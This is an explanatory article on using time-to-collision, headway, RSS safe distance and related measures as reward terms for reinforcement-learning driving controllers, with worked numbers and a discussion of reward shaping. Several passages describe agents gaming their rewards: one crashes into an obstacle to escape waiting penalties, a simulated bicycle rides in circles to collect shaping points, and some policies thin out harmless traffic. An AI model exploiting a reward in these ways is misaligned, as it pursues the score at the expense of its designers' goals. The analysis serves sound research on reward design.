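# Time-to-collision and other surrogate safety measures as reward terms for automated driving

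## What are surrogate safety measures, and why are they put into driving rewards?

Surrogate safety measures use the positions and speeds of vehicles to indicate the risk of a road crash without a crash having to occur. The most widely used is time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and path. Traffic engineers have used such measures since around 1970 to find dangerous junctions before enough crashes have been recorded to identify them. Researchers later began using them to train software for automated cars. They score the software at every moment as it learns by trial and error in simulation, and subtract points when TTC or a similar measure falls too low.

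A low TTC does no harm by itself, so penalizing it is worthwhile only if software that avoids low TTC also avoids crashes, without driving badly in ways TTC doesn't measure or increasing the danger to others. To judge that, it helps to know how the software is trained and what the measures were originally for.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software to make a sequence of decisions. At each time step *t* the software, or agent, observes the state $s_t$ of its surroundings and chooses an action $a_t$. The rule that maps one to the other is the policy, usually a neural network. The simulator then advances one step and returns a number, the reward $r_t$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

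$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number above 0 and at most 1.

One example is the car-following controller in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The state consists of the car's own speed, its speed relative to the car ahead, and the gap between them. Every 0.1 s, the policy chooses an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s². The reward combines terms for safety, efficiency and comfort, and the discount factor is 0.99.

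Their method trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the action value $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. It relies on this value being equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next step, so the effect of a reward spreads backwards through the estimates, one step at a time, from the step where it arrived.

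### The trouble with penalising only crashes

The simplest safety reward is a fixed penalty at a collision and zero at every other step. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) cites a dozen works that use it. This reward penalises the outcome that matters, but it is a poor signal to learn from, mostly because a competent driver hardly ever crashes.

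An untrained policy crashes constantly, but crashes become rare in the training data as the policy improves. If a policy crashes in one episode out of 10,000, a batch of 10,000 episodes has about a 37% chance of containing no crash, and nothing in such a batch distinguishes the policy from a perfect one. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proves more generally that for any event with probability *p* below 0.1, a sample of 1/*p* trials misses the event entirely with probability at least $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. The paper is about testing cars, but the same arithmetic applies to training them. It puts the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at one per million hours, so checking that a car is as good as a person would take 30 million miles of driving at 30 miles per hour.

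The penalty also arrives late. Suppose the policy settles into a very short gap, nothing happens for ten seconds, and then the car ahead brakes hard. With steps of 0.1 s, the penalty comes 100 steps after the mistake, and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces its effect on that decision to 37% of its full value. In most episodes the car ahead never brakes and the same short gap goes unpenalized, so the learner has to average over a great many episodes to find out that the gap was a bad choice.

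When the reward only penalizes crashes, every state before a crash earns zero. As Abouelazm and colleagues point out, a trajectory that narrowly misses another car therefore gets the same reward as one that keeps a generous distance. Tailgating still has a lower expected return, because it sometimes ends in a crash, and a critic with unlimited experience would learn this. A penalty on low TTC gives the learner an approximation of that knowledge in advance, so it matters how good the approximation is.

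*Balancing Progress and Safety*, a 2025 follow-up by the same group (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues), describes a more alarming case, in which an obstacle blocks the road and the reward penalizes the agent for every moment without progress. If the penalty is 1 point per second for waiting and 50 points for crashing, an agent that expects to wait longer than 50 seconds does better, ignoring discounting, by driving into the obstacle. The paper attributes this to the sparsity of the safety term, which is zero almost everywhere. That seems only half right, because the agent crashes when the total waiting penalty would exceed the crash penalty, and this depends on their weights. Abouelazm and colleagues accept that different weights may help, but don't think they solve the problem. A penalty for closing in on the obstacle would make crashing less attractive, but the penalty for a long enough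 wait could still outweigh it.

The 2024 review recommends keeping the collision penalty and adding a dense term, such as TTC or headway, that varies continuously with the risk at each step. Reinforcement learning researchers call this added term a shaping reward. They contrast it with the true reward, which measures the outcomes the designer wants.

### From counting near misses to timing them

Road engineers had too few crashes to learn from long before anyone trained a car to drive. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) describes a junction without traffic lights that has about four crashes a year. Because yearly counts vary by chance, an engineer needs around 100 crashes to estimate the underlying rate to within about 20%, which takes 25 years at this junction. Traffic is unlikely to stay the same for that long, and the method requires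 people to get hurt before anyone repairs the road.

The alternative was to count traffic conflicts, in which two road users come so close in space and time that they risk colliding unless one changes course or speed. Observers stood at junctions and noted hard braking and swerving. The technique began formally at General Motors Research Laboratories in the late 1960s, and road authorities used it to rank sites for rebuilding. In one study, the Federal Highway Administration found roughly 20,000 conflicts for every crash, which solves the problem of sample size. But nearly all conflicts end harmlessly, so their number is a good guide to crashes only as long as the harmless share stays about the same. That may be a reasonable assumption for a given junction with human drivers, but it is less obvious for an automated driver trained to keep the conflict count low.

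Observers also disagreed about what they saw. *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* (Hayward, 1972) proposed an objective scale for near misses, measured by the time remaining until collision. Reviews usually date TTC to Hayward's 1971 work. Other measures followed over the next decade, and the 2017 model by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added a safe distance with a rather different purpose.

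### The measures, with one example

Suppose the ego vehicle, which is the car the policy controls, is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) behind a lead car travelling at 20 m/s in the same motorway lane. The gap between the lead car's rear bumper and the ego vehicle's front bumper is 30 m.

**Time to collision** is the gap *d* divided by the closing speed:

$$TTC = \frac{d}{v_{ego} - v_{lead}} = \frac{30}{25-20} = 6 \text{ s}$$

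If the ego vehicle is no faster than the lead car, the two are not on a collision course and TTC has no finite value. Some researchers therefore use the inverse of TTC, which is 0.17 per second in this example and grows with danger. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) sets the inverse to zero when there is no collision course. When the two road users are not following the same lane, TTC requires a prediction of where both are heading. Hayward's definition assumes that each keeps its current speed and heading.

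**Time headway** is the time between the lead car and the ego vehicle passing the same point on the road. It is roughly the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed, so a 30 m gap at 25 m/s gives 1.2 s. Some authors measure from when the lead car's rear passes the point. Others measure from when its front passes, which gives 1.4 s for a car 4.5 m long.

The main difference between the two measures is that headway does not depend on the lead car's speed. Headway reflects how much time the ego vehicle would have if something went wrong, while TTC reflects whether something is already going wrong. Suppose the lead car brakes at 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle does not react. One second later, the gap is 22 m, the closing speed is 11 m/s, and TTC has dropped from 6 s to 2 s. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer TTC as a risk signal because a small value calls for an immediate response, whereas a short headway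 may not be critical. However, as the example shows, TTC can fall from a seemingly safe value to a dangerous one very quickly.

**The deceleration rate to avoid a crash** (DRAC) is the lowest constant braking rate that prevents the collision. If the lead car holds its speed, the ego vehicle has to lose 5 m/s of closing speed within 30 m:

$$DRAC = \frac{(v_{ego}-v_{lead})^2}{2d} = \frac{5^2}{2 \times 30} \approx 0.42 \text{ m/s}^2$$

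That is very gentle braking. DRAC also equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so the same TTC can require very different braking. At a gap of 120 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s, TTC is again 6 s, but the required braking is four times as hard. According to *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023), DRAC is the most widely used deceleration-based measure, and a later refinement, the Crash Potential Index, estimates the probability that DRAC exceeds the vehicle's available braking.

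**The safe distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety** (RSS) comes from the 2017 paper, whose authors worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye. It is the gap at which the rear car can still stop in time if the front car suddenly brakes hard and the rear car responds late:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\max,accel}\, \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\max,accel})^2}{2 a_{\min,brake}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 a_{\max,brake}} \right]_+$$

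- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front car.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a_{\max,accel}$ is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that response time.
- $a_{\min,brake}$ is the braking rate the rear car is sure to reach afterwards.
- $a_{\max,brake}$ is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.
- The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

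The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping. Subtracting $d_{\min}$ from the actual gap gives the safe-distance margin.

In the example, if the ego vehicle takes 1 s to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the RSS safe distance is 25 + 1 + 91 − 25 = 92 m and the margin is −62 m. With less cautious values (0.5 s, then 1, 6 and 7 m/s² in the same order), the safe distance falls to 38 m, and the ego vehicle is still 8 m too close. The same situation therefore needs only light braking according to DRAC but is dangerous according to RSS. Neither result is wrong, because DRAC is calculated as if the lead car carries on as before, and RSS as if it makes an emergency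 stop.

**Post-encroachment time** (PET) applies when two road users' paths cross. It is the time between the first one leaving the crossing area and the second arriving there. If a turning car clears the ego vehicle's lane and the ego vehicle reaches that spot 1.5 s later, PET is 1.5 s. Allen and colleagues introduced it in 1978. PET needs no assumption about future speed or direction, because observers measure it from recorded trajectories. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) therefore classes it as a post-interaction measure, separate from predictive ones such as TTC. This is a drawback for a controller, because the true value is available only when the encounter is over.

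### A change of purpose

Analysts used Hayward's scale and PET to observe human drivers. They reviewed each encounter afterward, reduced it to one number, and used many such numbers to compare sites. Gettman and Head, in *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models*, describe general agreement that more conflicts can indicate a less safe site, but continuing debate over how well conflicts predict crashes. This work did not require the measure to be accurate for a single car at a single moment, and the drivers gained nothing by improving their scores.

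RSS was a rule for automated cars from the start, meant to formalise the legal duty of care so that a manufacturer can prove that its car will not cause an accident. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must, after the response time, brake at $a_{\min,brake}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which does this never hits the car ahead, provided the car ahead does not brake harder than assumed or drive backwards. The proof does not cover a policy that is only penalised for breaking the rule. The 2024 review identified no leading reinforcement learning system that had built in RSS, and the same group's 2025 paper then derived a reward term from RSS.

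Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, observe that most studies record the lowest TTC of an encounter. If there was no crash, someone had already avoided it by that point. Such near misses are therefore an alternative to crashes rather than a stage leading to them, and they call the theoretical basis for predicting one from the other "quite shaky". They prefer Hydén's 1977 approach, which measures TTC when one of the road users begins to brake or swerve. A reward term uses TTC at every step, including those before anyone has reacted, so this objection probably matters less for training than for road surveys. They also object that road users often change speed or heading, especially at junctions, in which case the predicted collision may be fictitious. This problem affects both training and surveys.

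### How low is too low?

The designer needs a threshold to penalise low values. Zhu and colleagues report that TTC thresholds in the literature range from 1.5 s to 5 s. The motorway example has a TTC of 6 s, which is above all of these but below the 7 s threshold they chose for their own controller. In their recordings of a Californian freeway, 7 s separated the lowest tenth of TTC readings from the rest.

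Headway has the advantage that governments regulate it, but they do not agree either. CEDR's *Distance between vehicles* (2010), a survey that European road directors carried out in 2007 and 2008, gives these figures for ordinary cars:

| Country | Advice | Penalties start |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2 s | below 0.4 s |
| Finland | 2 s | below 1 s, at speeds over 60 km/h |
| France | 2 s | below 2 s |
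| Germany | 2 s, or half the speed in km/h taken as metres (1.8 s) | below a quarter of the speed (0.9 s) |
| Netherlands | 2 s | below 1 s |
| Norway | no figure | at 0.5 s, with loss of licence |
| Sweden | no figure | below 1 s; loss of licence below 0.5 s |
| United Kingdom | 2 s | no figure in law |

Zhu and colleagues note that several driver training programmes in the United States also teach 2 s. The ego vehicle in the example, at 1.2 s, falls short of the advice almost everywhere, but only France in this table would penalise it.

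The advised headway is longer than the one that draws a fine because the advice is based on human reaction times, while fines have to allow for how people actually drive. *Headway times and road safety* (2012), a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, gives reaction times from under one second to about two. A two-second headway therefore gives most drivers time to start braking, but not to stop, which takes nearly eight seconds from 120 km/h on a wet road. Many drivers keep less than that. On a Dutch motorway, cars travelling at about 90 km/h or more kept an average headway of less than one second. If everyone kept two seconds, a lane could carry 1,800 vehicles an hour, but in practice lanes carry 2,000 to 2,500. Penalising every headway under two seconds therefore encourages the policy to leave gaps that few human drivers leave, at the expense of road capacity.

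The recommended gap also depends on conditions. National Highways' *Tailgating and how to avoid it*, advice from the operator of England's motorways, recommends at least doubling the gap on wet roads and increasing it up to tenfold on ice. Lorries need more room than cars. An automated car may react faster than a person, which is a reason for a shorter gap, but the driver behind it can only react at human speed.

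No law sets a threshold for TTC, and its value is less stable. For the same encounter, it depends on which moment the analyst picks and how the software predicts the paths. TTC also doesn't show how severe a crash would be. Gettman and Head report a dispute over whether it measures severity at all, since speed is not part of it. A low threshold misses dangers that develop quickly, while a high one flags ordinary driving. In the freeway recordings of Zhu and colleagues, human drivers went below 5 s in 35% of car-following events.

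With RSS, the problem becomes how to choose the parameters. If the designer assumes that the lead car could stop dead, the safe distance in the example grows from 92 m to 117 m, which is too long for normal traffic to flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set the values, because choosing them means deciding what drivers may reasonably expect of each other. In a training reward, the person who writes the code makes that decision.

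## How is a measure turned into a reward term?

At every time step, the training software converts the current value of the measure into points and adds them to the points for progress and comfort. The usual form is a weighted sum:

$$r_t = w_s\, f(x_t) + w_p\, p_t - w_c\, c_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the measure, such as TTC, and $f$ is a function that is zero or close to zero for safe values and negative for dangerous ones. The progress term is $p_t$, the discomfort term is $c_t$, and each *w* is a weight. The designer must choose which vehicles to measure, where the penalty starts, how it grows from there, whether it has a limit, and how much weight it gets relative to the other terms. Published designs differ on all of these choices.

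### Which vehicles to measure

Zhu and colleagues measure only the vehicle ahead, which suits a controller that can only speed up or slow down within its lane. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025), Kumar, Mishra and colleagues do the same for a car approaching traffic lights. When the light is red, they place an imaginary stationary vehicle at the stop line, so the car learns to stop for a light much as it would for a stalled car.

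Other designs measure the vehicle ahead for several automated cars at once. Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic*, published test problems in which automated vehicles share the road with human drivers. Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels*, extended one of them, a motorway with on-ramps simulated in the Flow traffic framework, where a tenth of the motorway vehicles are automated. Their reward pays for high average speed and subtracts a headway term:

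$$\alpha \sum_{i} \max(1 - h_i,\, 0)$$

The sum runs over the automated vehicles, $h_i$ is the time headway of each in seconds, and $\alpha$ is a weight. Villarreal and colleagues include the term to keep traffic from bunching up, because bunching can set off stop-and-go waves. They therefore use headway, a safety measure, mainly to smooth traffic flow.

A merging car must account for more than the vehicle ahead, but *Autonomous Highway Merging in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) penalises only a short headway to that vehicle. *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2026) penalises low TTC to the vehicle ahead and also a distance of 12 m or less to the leader or follower in the target lane. *Co-Optimization of On-Ramp Merging and Plug-In Hybrid Electric Vehicle Power Split* (2022) penalises the merging car more directly, in proportion to how hard the car behind it brakes. A few designs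 apply the same penalty to the gaps in front and behind.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, go furthest. A roadside computer steers all the automated cars at an intersection and receives a single reward, which includes a penalty for every pair of interacting vehicles within a set radius:

$$-2 \sum_{(i,j)} \exp\left(-\frac{TTC_{ij}}{3}\right), \qquad TTC_{ij} = \frac{d_{ij}}{\max(|v_i - v_j|,\, \epsilon)}$$

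The distance between the two vehicles is $d_{ij}$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This version of TTC ignores direction, so two cars moving apart are penalized as much as two cars approaching each other at the same distance and relative speed. It also covers only pairs of vehicles, although the system must protect pedestrians and cyclists too.

When penalties are summed, many harmless situations can add up to the same penalty as one dangerous one. In Yu and colleagues' formula, twenty pairs with a TTC of 10 s receive the same total penalty as one pair with a TTC of 1 s. Their simulated intersections held 20 vehicles, which can form 190 pairs if the radius is large enough. In the Flow term, five cars following at 0.8 s receive the same total penalty as one car touching the vehicle ahead. The policy can therefore raise its reward by thinning out traffic that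 was never in danger.

| Design | Vehicles measured | Measure and threshold | Crash penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | vehicle ahead | TTC, 7 s | none |
| Villarreal and colleagues | vehicle ahead of each automated car | headway, 1 s | none |
| Kumar and colleagues | vehicle ahead | TTC, 4 s | −50 |
| Ibork and colleagues | vehicle ahead; leader and follower in the target lane | TTC, 1.2 s; distance, 12 m | −1 |
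| Yu and colleagues | all interacting pairs within a radius | TTC, no threshold | −50 |

### Where the penalty starts

Kumar and colleagues took their 4 s threshold from an earlier reinforcement learning study, while Zhu and colleagues took theirs from recorded drivers. Ibork and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Ayres and others for their TTC threshold of 1.2 s, but that study is about the time headway that motorway drivers prefer, which is a different quantity: 1.2 s is an ordinary value for headway, whereas a TTC that short is an emergency.

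With a TTC threshold of 1.2 s, the penalty can begin too late for braking to prevent a crash. The cars in *Z-Merge* can brake at 4.5 m/s², and at that TTC the required braking (DRAC) stays within this limit only for closing speeds up to 10.8 m/s. At higher closing speeds, the penalty still has some use because the critic carries its effect back to earlier decisions, but it works much like a crash penalty that arrives a second early. With the 4 s threshold of Kumar and colleagues and braking at 4 m/s², braking is sufficient for closing speeds up to 32 m/s, more than twice the speed limit in their simulation.

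Yu and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by using an exponential penalty, which shrinks gradually as TTC increases and never reaches zero. They still had to choose how quickly it shrinks, and the 3 in their formula makes it fall by 63% for every extra 3 s of TTC. That choice has much the same effect as setting a threshold.

### How the penalty grows

The table gives the main shapes for a measure *x* with threshold $x_0$. The first five apply below the threshold and are zero above it. The sigmoid and the exponential apply at all values of *x*, and the constants *s* and $\beta$ set how gradually they approach zero.

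| Shape | Formula | As *x* approaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Step | $-1$ | stays at −1 |
| Hinge | $-(x_0 - x)$ | approaches $-x_0$ |
| Quadratic | $(x/x_0)^2 - 1$ | approaches −1 |
| Logarithm | $\ln(x/x_0)$ | falls without limit |
| Inverse | $-x_0/x$ | falls without limit |
| Sigmoid | $-1/(1 + e^{(x - x_0)/s})$ | approaches −1 if *s* is small |
| Exponential | $-e^{-x/\beta}$ | approaches −1 |

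The learner compares one action with another, so the slope of the penalty curve matters as much as the size of the penalty. With a step, a policy already below the threshold gains nothing by opening the gap slightly. The PDM Score, a benchmark score that some developers now use as a reward, treats TTC this way, as pass or fail. A sigmoid smooths the step, so it rewards small improvements close to the threshold. A hinge, as in the Flow term, rewards each extra tenth of a second of headway equally up to the threshold and gives no reward for headway beyond it.

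An exponential penalty in headway, $-e^{-h/\beta}$, fits the assumption that more room is always a little safer. Because it penalizes every gap, it needs a progress term to keep the policy from falling ever further behind. Inverse penalties rise most steeply at close range. *Towards Robust On-Ramp Merging via Augmented Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses inverse powers of two distances, apparently the gaps in front and behind, each as a fraction of a maximum distance. The 2025 reward by Abouelazm and colleagues extends the idea to two dimensions, with a risk field around the car whose size depends on the RSS safe distance.

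The logarithm and the quadratic look similar on a graph, but the logarithm gives more reward for raising a low TTC and the quadratic gives more for raising a higher one. Suppose the policy raises a car's TTC from 0.5 s to 1 s. The reward increases by 0.69 points with the logarithm of Zhu and colleagues, but by only 0.05 with the quadratic of Kumar and colleagues, because the quadratic is almost flat near zero. The quadratic gives 0.23 points for raising TTC from 3.5 s to 4 s. Kumar and colleagues say correctly that their formula heavily penalises near-crash situations, but it gives little reward for making them slightly less severe.

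### The car-following reward of 2019

The design in the preprint by Zhu and colleagues is a good example to work through in full because it is simple and later designs, including that of Kumar and colleagues, borrow from it. The data came from 45 minutes of recordings of a 500 m stretch of the I-80 freeway in Emeryville, California, on an afternoon in April 2005, as congestion built up. Zhu and colleagues extracted 1,341 car-following events, in which one vehicle followed another in the same lane for more than 15 s, and used 938 for training and the rest for testing. In the simulation, the lead car repeats its recorded movements while the policy drives the following car from its recorded starting speed and gap.

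The reward has three parts, each with a weight of 1:

$$r = F_{TTC} + F_{headway} - \frac{jerk^2}{3600}$$

**The TTC part** is $\log(TTC/7)$ when TTC lies between 0 and 7 s, and zero otherwise.

**The headway part** rewards the policy for following at the distance that the recorded drivers kept. Zhu and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution, a bell curve with a long tail on the right, to the recorded headways:

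$$F_{headway} = \frac{1}{h\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\left(-\frac{(\ln h - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \mu = 0.4226,\ \sigma = 0.4365$$

The reward at each step is the height of this curve at the current headway *h*. It peaks at 0.66 for a headway of about 1.3 s. A headway of 1 s gives 0.57, but the 2 s that driving instructors recommend gives only 0.38, because the curve describes how people drove on a crowded freeway. Zhu and colleagues call this the efficiency part, but it is also partly a safety term, since a headway of 0.5 s gives just 0.07.

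The jerk term penalises sudden changes in acceleration. The controller's acceleration limits and step length limit jerk to 60 m/s³, so dividing the squared jerk by 3,600 keeps the penalty between 0 and 1.

The next table compares the TTC penalty with the penalties in the later designs. The values are unweighted, and all logarithms are natural. The figures for Yu and colleagues are for a single pair of vehicles.

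| TTC | Zhu and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues | Ibork and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 3.5 s | −0.69 | −0.23 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 1 s | −1.95 | −0.94 | −0.37 | −0.72 |
| 0.1 s | −4.25 | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.97 |

In the 2019 reward, the TTC penalty exceeds the maximum headway reward only when TTC falls below about 3.6 s. Between 3.6 s and 7 s, a car can close in on the one ahead and still earn a positive reward overall if its headway is good.

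The reward levelled off after about 20 training passes, at roughly 0.64 points per step. This is almost the maximum, so the trained policy must have kept its headway close to the peak of the curve and rarely incurred the other two penalties. TTC fell below 5 s at some point in about 8% of the simulated events, compared with nearly 35% of the recorded human ones. The policy always kept a headway between 1 and 2 s, while the human drivers' headways ranged from almost 0 to 6 s.

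Zhu and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that the policy drives much more safely than the people did, because they judged the policy by TTC, the quantity it had trained on. The result shows that the policy learned to avoid what the reward penalised. The paper gives no crash count. The lead cars repeated what they had done on one afternoon, and Kumar and colleagues note that recorded traffic lacks the critical situations in which a car has to brake as hard as it can. Zhu and colleagues also picked the version of the policy that scored best on the test events, so those events were not a fully independent test.

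It is also unclear how much the TTC part contributed, because a car that always keeps a headway of 1 to 2 s will rarely have a very low TTC. Training a second policy with only the headway and jerk parts would have settled this, but the paper doesn't report such a policy.

### Limits and crash penalties

Zhu and colleagues describe the logarithm as approaching negative infinity as TTC approaches zero, but the penalty grows slowly and is only 8.9 points at a TTC of one millisecond. The reward also has no term for the crash itself. Once the two cars overlap, the gap is negative and the formula gives a TTC penalty of zero.

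Kumar and colleagues fix this by penalizing danger and collisions separately. Their TTC penalty is limited to −1, which puts it on the same scale as the other terms, while a collision subtracts a further 50 points and ends the episode. They chose 50 after trying different values. However, their paper lists 50 as both the penalty and its weight, and the reward formula multiplies the two, which gives 2,500.

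Danger usually lasts for many steps, so comparing the penalty for one step with the penalty for a crash can be misleading. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches the lead car at a constant closing speed until they collide. Without discounting, the TTC penalties add up to about 70 points for Zhu and colleagues, about 100 for Kumar and colleagues with their weight of 1.5, and about 7 in *Z-Merge*, where the crash penalty is 1. For Kumar and colleagues, a crash also ends the episode, so the policy loses future reward. Good following earns up to 1.5 points per step, for a discounted total of up to 150 with their discount factor of 0.99. If the crash penalty is 50, the policy may lose more from the end of the episode than from the penalty.

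These totals depend on the time step, which is 0.1 s in Zhu and colleagues' work and 0.04 s in Kumar and colleagues'. Halving the step doubles the number of TTC penalties during the same approach but leaves the crash penalty unchanged. A designer who copies the weights to a simulator with a different time step can therefore change the balance between near-miss and crash penalties without noticing.

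The distance penalty in *Z-Merge* is stranger, because in a single step it can exceed the penalty for a collision. Within 12 m of the leader or follower in the target lane, the penalty is 12 divided by the distance in metres. The car loses 1 point per step at 12 m, as much as for a collision, and 2 points at 6 m. Ibork and colleagues then pass each part of the reward through tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. This reduces the penalties to 0.76 points for a collision and 0.96 for being 6 m away, so the close merge is still penalized more.

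Their policy crashed less often as more of the traffic became automated. About 6.3% of the automated cars collided when they made up 5% of the vehicles, and 2.7% collided when they made up 60%. A rival method that only adjusted gaps and never changed lanes kept collisions at or below about 0.1%, but far fewer of its ramp vehicles merged. Because the methods differ in much more than their safety terms, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the TTC and distance penalties.

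Some designers back up the reward with a rule that overrides the policy. In Kumar and colleagues' system, if the gap drops below a calculated safe distance, the software ignores the policy and brakes at 4 m/s². They liken this to a safeguard in the 2020 journal version of Zhu and colleagues' work. For a car travelling at 15 m/s behind one travelling at 10 m/s, the override takes over at a gap of 38 m. TTC is then 7.6 s, so the car brakes well before the TTC penalty would start at 4 s. The override is probably sensible, but if such a system never crashes, the TTC term may be only a small part of the reason.

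### Weighing safety against progress and comfort

A TTC penalty alone does not encourage a car to keep up with traffic, since a car that stays far behind never incurs it. Kumar and colleagues therefore add a reward for keeping a desired gap of 2 m plus 1.5 s of travel at the current speed. They use distance instead of time because time headway becomes very large as a car slows to a stop, which happens often at traffic lights. The reward falls more steeply when the gap is too short than when it is too long.

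Terms with equal weights can differ in influence. In the 2019 reward, all three weights are 1, but the trained policy kept its jerk within 5 m/s³, where the penalty is only 0.007 points per step, about 1% of the headway reward. Kumar and colleagues divide jerk by its maximum, take the fourth root and multiply by 2, so the penalty at 5 m/s³ is 0.85 points, the same as for a step with a TTC of 2.6 s. Braking can still increase the total reward, because the jerk lasts only a moment while a low TTC may persist for seconds, but this reward favors gentle braking much more strongly than the 2019 design does.

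Most designers set the weights by trial and error. Kumar and colleagues tuned theirs by hand and argue that expert judgement is crucial. Yu and colleagues adjusted theirs over repeated training runs, giving priority to avoiding collisions. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues list this way of combining objectives among the main weaknesses of driving rewards. One difficulty, as in the example of the blocked road, is that any weighted sum treats a crash as equivalent to losing some amount of other reward. In the reward of Yu and colleagues, each metre of progress earns 0.5 points and a collision subtracts 50, which cancels the reward for 100 m of progress. The cars also miss a 100-point bonus if the crash stops any of them from reaching its destination.

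## Does adding the term change which policy is best?

A safety term can help the learner find a policy that is already best under the true reward, or it can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a form of extra reward that cannot change which policy is best. The usual penalties on low TTC and short headway do not have that form.

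### Hints that change the goal

A toy problem in Klassen's 2016 lecture on that paper shows how a hint can go wrong. A bicycle moves along a row of positions towards a goal worth 100 points, and every step subtracts 1 point. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so rocking back and forth forever gains 1 point per round trip and earns more in total than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 m.

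The remedy is to take the 3 points back whenever the bicycle moves the wrong way. In the general version, the designer gives every state *s* a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the discounted change in potential at each step:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that any policy which is optimal for the true reward plus *F* is also optimal for the true reward alone, and vice versa. One way to see why is to add up the shaping rewards over an episode that runs from $s_0$ to $s_N$:

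$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so these potentials cancel and only those of the first and last states remain. The policy does not affect the starting state, so if the potential at the end is zero, the term adds the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to every policy's return. Adding the same constant to every return preserves the full ranking of policies, including which one is best.

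Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling the true reward, any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy optimal in some problem. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the converse holds only when the designer assumes nothing about the dynamics or the true reward. A plain TTC penalty may leave the best policy unchanged in a particular simulator, but its form does not guarantee this.

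*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for several learning algorithms, adding the shaping reward has the same effect on learning as starting with the potential as the estimate of the action values. A potential based on TTC is therefore a first guess that low TTC is bad, which the agent then corrects from experience.

### What the proof needs

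The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why with an agent that chooses between two final states. One is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10, while the other is worth nothing and has a potential of 1,000. If the starting potential is zero, the shaped rewards are $100 + 10\gamma$ and $1000\gamma$, so the agent picks the worthless state whenever $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.1.

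Under this condition, a driving policy can earn a bonus for the final step into a crash. Suppose the potential is 0 at a safe TTC and falls to −1 as TTC approaches zero. A crash ends the episode, so its potential has to be 0, and the final step earns a shaping reward of about +1. The episode's total is still correct, because this reward cancels the point the car lost while its TTC was falling. But early in training, when the value estimates are poor, the bonus could reinforce crashing.

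Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured this effect in a small grid world. The agent had to reach a goal by crossing a line of lava through a single opening, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. In the first 500,000 training steps, 23% of episodes ended in lava with no shaping, and 53% did with a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal. They also tried a lower potential for cells next to the lava, the closest thing in their study to a TTC potential, and 56% of episodes ended in lava. Their task had no penalty for entering the lava beyond losing the goal reward. A 1-point bonus should matter much less in a driving reward with a 50-point crash penalty.

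If a designer forgets the rule and leaves the potential at −1 after a crash, they in effect raise the crash penalty by one point. This is fairly harmless, but it changes the objective. When training cuts an episode off at a time limit, Grześ sets the potential to zero, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep its ordinary value and accept a small error. With their discount factor of 0.99 and limit of 324 steps, the error is at most 4% of the largest potential.

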